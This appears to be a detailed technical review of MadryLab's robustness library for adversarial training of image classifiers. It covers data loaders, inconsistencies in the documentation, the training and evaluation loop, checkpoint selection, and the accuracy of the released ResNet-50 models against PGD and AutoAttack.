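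The command-line option `--dataset` accepts `custom_imagenet`, but this choice looks unusable. CustomImageNet requires a list of class groupings, and none of the 33 command-line settings can hold one. The main script in Part 1, which the lab describes as nearly identical to the command-line tool, creates each dataset from its path alone, which would raise an error with CustomImageNet.

### Changing the data, the dataset or the network

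A Python script can replace parts of the run that can't be changed from the command line, including the loss, the accuracy function and the logging. It can also use one of three loader tools to alter the data before it reaches the model.

LambdaLoader applies a function to every batch as the loader serves it, after any data augmentation. It suits changes that should be random each time, such as fresh label noise. TransformedLoader applies its function once, before training, and stores the result, which suits experiments with random labels, where each image must keep the same wrong label throughout. MadryLab's *robustness.loaders module* adds PerEpochLoader, which also stores the whole dataset but recomputes it at the start of each epoch.

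TransformedLoader holds the entire dataset in memory, so it works reliably only on small datasets. At four bytes per value, CIFAR-10's training set takes about 0.6 GB, while ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at 224 × 224 would take about 770 GB. MadryLab made what it called a critical fix to the loader in version 1.1.post2, so results from earlier versions may be unreliable.

To add a dataset, a user subclasses DataSet, passes the seven settings to its constructor and writes a get_model method, which can be a single line that picks a network from one of the two model folders. A script can use the new class straight away, but the table of per-dataset defaults has no entry for it, so the user should set the epochs, weight decay and learning-rate interval explicitly.

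To add an architecture, the user writes an ordinary PyTorch module and passes it to `make_and_restore_model` in place of an architecture name. MadryLab's *Using robustness as a general training library (Part 2)* demonstrates this with a network of one hidden layer. Training requires nothing more, but tasks such as representation inversion need a `forward` method that accepts the options `with_latent`, `fake_relu` and `no_relu`. If a network's `forward` method lacks these options, as it may when the network comes from another library, setting `add_custom_forward=True` stops the wrapper from passing them on. MadryLab warns on its reference page that `make_and_restore_model` ignores `resume_path` when the architecture is not given as a name. A user who trains such a network may therefore have to load its weights by hand afterwards.

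To use a new dataset or architecture from the command line, the user has to clone the repository, edit it and install the edited copy. A new dataset needs an entry in the DATASETS dictionary, and a new architecture needs its own file in a model folder and an import line.

### The documentation

The documentation is extensive for research code by a few students. It has six walkthroughs, a changelog and an API reference, and MadryLab's *Index* links every documented class and function. The walkthroughs cover the command line, input manipulation, training (in two parts), ImageNet groupings and BREEDS. Most come with a downloadable Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code, and Ecosyste.ms lists Jupyter Notebook as the repository's main language. The tutorials are best where they explain a decision, as with the argparse defaults, or point out a weakness, as with TransformedLoader's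 memory use.

They are much less reliable in the details. The front page's attack sample, with its missing comma and undefined `make_adv`, has a further fault: it passes `state_dict_path` to make_and_restore_model, whose documented signature has no such parameter. The undefined name was already there in the version 1.0 description that MadryLab published in August 2019, so apparently nobody ran the sample before publishing it or in the years after. Other pages contradict each other:

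| Page | What it has | What conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line walkthrough | `--weight_decay` | The argument list has `weight-decay` |
| Command-line walkthrough | Five datasets | The library has eight |
| Command-line walkthrough | `checkpoint.pt.best` in a command | `checkpoint.best.pt` in the folder listing |
| Command-line walkthrough | A `ckpts` table in the log store | Version 1.2 removed it |
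| Command-line walkthrough | Code that stores the log in `l_df` | The next line reads `ldf` |
| Training tutorial, Part 2 | `TRAIN_TRANSFORMS(32)` in the text | `TRAIN_TRANSFORMS_DEFAULT(32)` in the code |
| Training tutorial, Part 2 | Instructions to edit `DATASET_TO_CONFIG` | Per-dataset values are in `TRAINING_DEFAULTS` |
| Datasets reference | A `seed` parameter, 1 by default | The signature has `subset_seed`, None by default |
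| Loaders reference | `CIFAR10` | The class is `CIFAR` |

Several of these look like leftovers from before version 1.2, which changed many options. Others are slips. In the walkthrough's option list, the help for `--save-ckpt-iters` reads "-1 for bash" where the defaults module has "-1 for none", perhaps because of a careless search-and-replace. The entry for `--config-path` has a description but is missing the option's name. The reference page for datasets describes `custom_class` as a class from torchvision.models, but that package holds networks, so the right one must be torchvision.datasets.

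Most of these mistakes make Python or argparse stop with an error, so a user loses a few minutes. Samples that run but don't do what they are meant to do are worse, and Part 2 of the training tutorial has two. Its label-noise function picks 10% of the labels and shifts each by 0 to 8 places, the same mistake as in the front page's targeted attack. A shift of 0 leaves a label unchanged, so the real noise rate is 8.9%, and no label changes to the class just before it in the list. The random-label example is supposed to start from a loader without data augmentation, but the script earlier on the page creates that loader with augmentation on, which is the default. TransformedLoader would then store a single random crop of each image, and training would augment those crops again.

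Where two pages disagree, the function signatures in the API reference are the safest guide, because Sphinx, a documentation generator, takes them from the source code, while the lab wrote the parameter descriptions and walkthroughs by hand. However, the generated part of the reference wrongly lists the base class of several model classes as `_MockObject` instead of PyTorch's `nn.Module`. Sphinx uses `_MockObject` as a stand-in when PyTorch isn't installed.

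## The training and evaluation loop and the released models

### From a batch to a weight update

The command-line tool and a Python script both end by calling `train_model`, which takes the settings, the model and the two data loaders. MadryLab's reference page, *robustness.train module*, documents this function and `eval_model`, which evaluates a model without training it.

`train_model` first sets up its optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which updates the weights after every batch and carries over part of the previous update. In adversarial training, each batch of images x with labels y then goes through four steps:

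1. PGD attacks x using the current weights θ and returns adversarial images.
2. The network classifies those images, and the loop averages the cross-entropy loss over the batch. The unmodified images don't enter the loss.
3. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients layer by layer, gives the gradient g of that loss with respect to the weights.
4. The optimizer updates the weights.

The last step is

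$$v \leftarrow \mu v + g + \lambda\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta v$$

where v is a decaying sum of past gradients, μ is the momentum, λ is the weight decay and η is the learning rate. Standard training leaves out the first step and classifies x itself.

The defaults are the same for standard and adversarial training. The last two rows here follow from the others and the size of each training set:

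| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 150 | 200 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning-rate drops | Tenfold, every 50 epochs | Tenfold, every 50 epochs |
| Final learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Weight updates | About 59,000 | About 1 million |
| Attack gradients at 7 steps | About 410,000 | About 7 million |

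A user can replace the default learning-rate drops with a list of epochs and multipliers. For example, `[(0, 1), (60, 0.1)]` keeps the learning rate at 0.1 until epoch 60 and then lowers it to 0.01. The reference page misspells this setting as `custom_lr_multplier`, and a script that copies the misspelling would probably train on the default schedule without warning.

By a rough count, adversarial training with a seven-step attack takes six to eight times as much compute as standard training. Suppose a forward pass through the network takes 1 unit of compute and a backward pass takes 2, 1 for carrying gradients back through the layers and 1 for the gradients of the weights. A standard update then takes 3 units. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients, so it takes 2 units if the code skips them and 3 if it doesn't. Seven steps take 14 to 21 units, scoring the final step for use_best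 takes 1, and the weight update takes 3, for a total of 18 to 25. With the 20 steps in the lab's sample script, the ratio to standard training rises to between 15 and 21.

### Evaluation, logs and checkpoints

By default, the loop measures accuracy on the validation images every five epochs. It always measures robust accuracy as well in an adversarial run, and can optionally do so in a standard run. Measuring robust accuracy adds little computation to an adversarial run on CIFAR-10, because the loop attacks 10,000 validation images for every 250,000 training images.

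Evaluation uses the same attack settings as training, except that random restarts apply only to evaluation. The robust accuracy logged in a default run is therefore measured against a 7-step attack. The 2017 network lost about four points when the attack went from 7 steps to 20, so the logged number is useful for monitoring a run but too high to publish. `eval_model` can test the finished model with more steps. The sample command in MadryLab's walkthrough uses 100 steps at ε = 0.5, with a step size of 0.1, eight times the step size the lab used for its published evaluations.

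If the user supplies a Cox store, the loop writes its results there. The logs table records standard and robust validation accuracy, both validation losses, and the training accuracy and loss. MadryLab's example finds the epoch with the highest `nat_prec1` (standard accuracy). For a robust model, `adv_prec1` is usually the column to search.

The same folder holds two checkpoints, `checkpoint.latest.pt` and `checkpoint.best.pt`. Setting `save-ckpt-iters` to a positive number also keeps checkpoints from regular intervals.

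MadryLab doesn't document which accuracy determines the best checkpoint. It is very likely robust accuracy in adversarial training and standard accuracy otherwise. Users can check this for their own runs because the library has stored accuracies in the checkpoint files since version 1.2. The accuracy in `checkpoint.best.pt` should match the highest value in one of the two accuracy columns.

The choice of checkpoint matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. In their code release *robust overfitting*, Rice and colleagues report that robust accuracy on test images often peaks about one epoch after a drop in the learning rate, and that training to convergence then lowers it. Stopping early improved robust test error by 8%. They saw the same behaviour on several datasets and under both norms.

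In a default CIFAR-10 run, the learning rate first drops after 50 epochs, so the best model may appear with almost 100 epochs left. `checkpoint.latest.pt` would then hold a noticeably worse model. The loop could also miss the best model because it evaluates only every five epochs, and setting `log-iters` to 1 avoids that.

For CIFAR-10, the library uses the test set as its validation set. If the loop keeps the checkpoint that scores highest on those 10,000 images, the score no longer measures accuracy on unseen data. At around 53% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of test images is about half a point, and selecting the best of about 30 evaluations will add part of that error to the score. The inflation is probably well under one point, because all the checkpoints are evaluated on the same images and their errors are largely correlated. This is much smaller than the gain from early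 stopping, but it can still decide a close comparison between two methods.

The remedy is to hold out a few thousand of the 50,000 training images. `train_model` accepts any pair of loaders, so a script can pass a loader of the held-out images for validation and save the test images for a single call to `eval_model` at the end.

### Where users can change the loop

Six of the settings take a function that the user writes:

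| Setting | What the function receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `custom_train_loss` | Logits, labels | One number for the batch |
| `custom_adv_loss` | Model, images, labels | One loss per image, and the model's output |
| `regularizer` | Model, images, labels | One number to add to the training loss |
| `custom_accuracy` | Model output, labels | Top-1 and top-5 accuracy |
| `iteration_hook` | Model, iteration number, training or evaluation, images, labels | Nothing |
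| `epoch_hook` | Model, a dictionary of logged results | Nothing |

Anyone who changes the training loss must also supply a loss for the attack. Otherwise the attack could maximize one loss while the network trains on another. The attack needs a separate loss value for each image because it picks the best iterate for each one individually.

In the tutorial's example, MadryLab multiplies each logit by 10 with probability one half, and calls this a terrible idea in practice. It also makes use_best unreliable, because that option compares losses to decide which image to keep. The attack loss draws new random multipliers each time it is computed, so the attack may keep an image because of a lucky draw rather than its pixels. A user with a random loss can avoid this by fixing the draw for the whole attack or turning use_best off.

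The regularizer is for penalties that the attack should ignore. With a regularizer r, the loop trains on

$$L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y) + r(\theta, x, y), \qquad \delta^* \approx \arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

so the attack raises only the first term. A penalty on large weights fits here. A penalty that should also hold on the worst-case image belongs in the two custom losses instead.

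MadryLab describes the custom accuracy function as just for logging. The training loop probably also uses its result to pick the best checkpoint, in which case changing the function can change which weights the library saves as best. The `disable_no_grad` option keeps gradients available for accuracy functions that need them on validation images.

Hooks don't affect training unless the user's code changes the model. The lab's example computes the norm of all the weights, treated as one vector, and logs it to a table in the Cox store. An iteration hook also runs during evaluation, so the example first checks that the loop is training. The epoch hook runs every epoch, but its dictionary includes validation results that the loop measures only every few epochs. With the default interval, a hook that plots `adv_prec1` will probably plot the same value several times in a row.

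Users can make two further changes without supplying a function. The first is to set a schedule for ε, in the same format as the learning-rate schedule. Some users start with a small ε and raise it over the first epochs, because a new network may struggle to learn anything under a strong attack. The schedule multiplies ε but not the step size. If a run with a final ε of 0.5 and a step size of 0.125 starts at a tenth of that ε, each early step is 2.5 times as large as ε.

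The other is `update_params`, a list of the weights to train. It is useful for transfer learning, where a user keeps most of a trained network and fits only the last layer to a new dataset. Batch normalization's stored averages aren't weights, so they normally keep changing during training, even in layers the user meant to freeze.

### Accuracy of the released models

MadryLab released trained ResNet-50 checkpoints with the library. The lab evaluated each model at each test ε using PGD with 20 steps and with 100 steps. It trained all the models with the standard-training settings, without tuning hyperparameters, and expected tuning to add a few percentage points of robust accuracy. It didn't state whether the checkpoints hold the best or the last weights of each run.

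These are the results for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, with robust accuracy against the 100-step attack:

| ε-test | Standard training | ε-train 0.25 | ε-train 0.5 | ε-train 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard accuracy) | 95.25% | 92.77% | 90.83% | 81.62% |
| 0.25 | 7.34% | 81.19% | 82.31% | 75.53% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 62.13% | 70.11% | 68.61% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 20.66% | 40.22% | 52.61% |
| 2.0 | 0.00% | 0.46% | 4.97% | 18.05% |

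Training at ε = 0.25 lowers standard accuracy by 2.5 points and raises robust accuracy at that ε from 7% to 81%. Increasing the training ε from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers standard accuracy by another 9 points and also makes the model slightly less accurate against attacks of size 0.5.

Oddly, in the row for ε-test 0.25, the model trained at 0.5 beats the one trained at 0.25, by 82.31% to 81.19%, or 112 images out of 10,000. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.55 points, so the gap would be about two standard errors. Both models were tested on the same images, so the real error is probably smaller, and the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the gap. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out because the lab gives only one result per setting.

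If the effect is real, overfitting could explain it. A network that learns to resist changes of up to 0.25 on its training images may have less margin on new ones, and training at a somewhat larger ε leaves extra margin. In any case, for attacks of size 0.25, the larger ε raises robust accuracy by only about one point and lowers standard accuracy by two.

For the other models, the table compares robust accuracy at ε-train with that of a network with standard training under the same 100-step attack:

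| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε-train | Standard network, same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.03% | 53.29% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 3.0 | 57.90% | 35.09% | 0.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.42% | 33.38% | 0.03% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 47.91% | 19.52% | 0.01% |

The standard ImageNet network has 76.13% standard accuracy, and the robust ImageNet networks score 14 to 28 points lower, compared with a drop of 8 points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model. An ℓ2 limit of 3.0, spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values of a 224 × 224 colour image, allows a change of about 0.008 per value. That is slightly less than the change per value that an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows on a CIFAR-10 image.

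The two ImageNet ℓ∞ models have nearly the same accuracy when tested at ε = 4/255, with 33.38% for the model trained at 4/255 and 33.03% for the one trained at 8/255. The 8/255 model is more accurate only against larger perturbations, and its standard accuracy is 14.5 points lower, so the 4/255 model is the better choice for most purposes.

### How well the numbers hold up

MadryLab stopped at 100 steps because the results were so close to those at 20. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model, the extra 80 steps lowered robust accuracy only from 53.49% to 53.29%. This shows that this version of PGD had nearly stopped improving, though a different attack might still do better.

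AutoAttack is a stronger attack than PGD. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Researchers usually give 49.25% as the released ℓ∞ model's accuracy under AutoAttack, about 4 points below the lab's number. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for roughly 400 of the 5,329 test images that the model still classified correctly under PGD. The model is still robust, but 49.25% is the fairer figure for comparisons.

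*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of defences that tests every model with AutoAttack. The loading example on its package page is a 2019 model with 59.53% robust accuracy at 8/255, about 10 points above the MIT checkpoint from the same year. The model that led the ranking in about 2024 reached 71.07%, 22 points above the MIT checkpoint, and the best result in 2025 and 2026 should be at least that good. The MIT model is now a baseline, and beating it is not much of an achievement for a new defence.

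The released model, however, is almost 8 points more accurate against 20-step PGD than the 2017 network, which had 45.8% with about the same standard accuracy. The comparison is inexact because the step sizes and architectures differ, but the training method is essentially the same.

Ordinary training settings may account for much of the gap. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) starts from a similar puzzle: Rice and colleagues had got much higher robust accuracy from PGD training than the 2017 paper, even without early stopping. It compares their code with that of TRADES, a rival training method, and finds three differences that researchers rarely mentioned:

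| Setting | TRADES | Rice and colleagues | MIT library's CIFAR-10 defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Start of the attack | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Unmodified image |
| Batch normalization during the attack | Evaluation mode | Training mode | Very likely evaluation mode |

Together, such differences can shift robust accuracy by about 5%, which is more than the improvement reported for many new defences. The MIT library's defaults match neither code base. Its released numbers are therefore a poor control for a method trained with other code, and a careful comparison would involve retraining the baseline with the same settings as the new method.

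### Later use of the code and models

The October 2021 paper on MadryLab's project list presents certified defences against adversarial patches that use vision transformers. *Unadversarial Examples* (2020), also on the list, reverses the goal of an adversarial attack by designing objects that are easier for a network to recognise.

The robust ImageNet models from the lab's transfer-learning paper are probably more useful now than the original checkpoints. MadryLab uploaded 69 files in one commit in July 2023, including networks wider than the ResNet-50. One model was trained with an ℓ2 ε of 0.01, which is far too small to provide much defence, but the paper was about how well the features transfer to other tasks. The file names mix two scales. The ℓ2 values assume pixel values between 0 and 1, but the 4.0 in `wide_resnet50_2_linf_eps4.0` must mean 4/255, because an ℓ∞ change of 4 would be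 no limit on pixels in that range.

MadryLab saved the older checkpoints with PyTorch 1.1.0 and version 0.2.9 of dill, a package for storing Python objects. Users who get an error loading them may need to switch to those versions.

Development of the package has ended, but its step classes also remain in thu-ml's ARES library, with the same names and methods. A threat model written for the MIT library should therefore need few changes to run in ARES.
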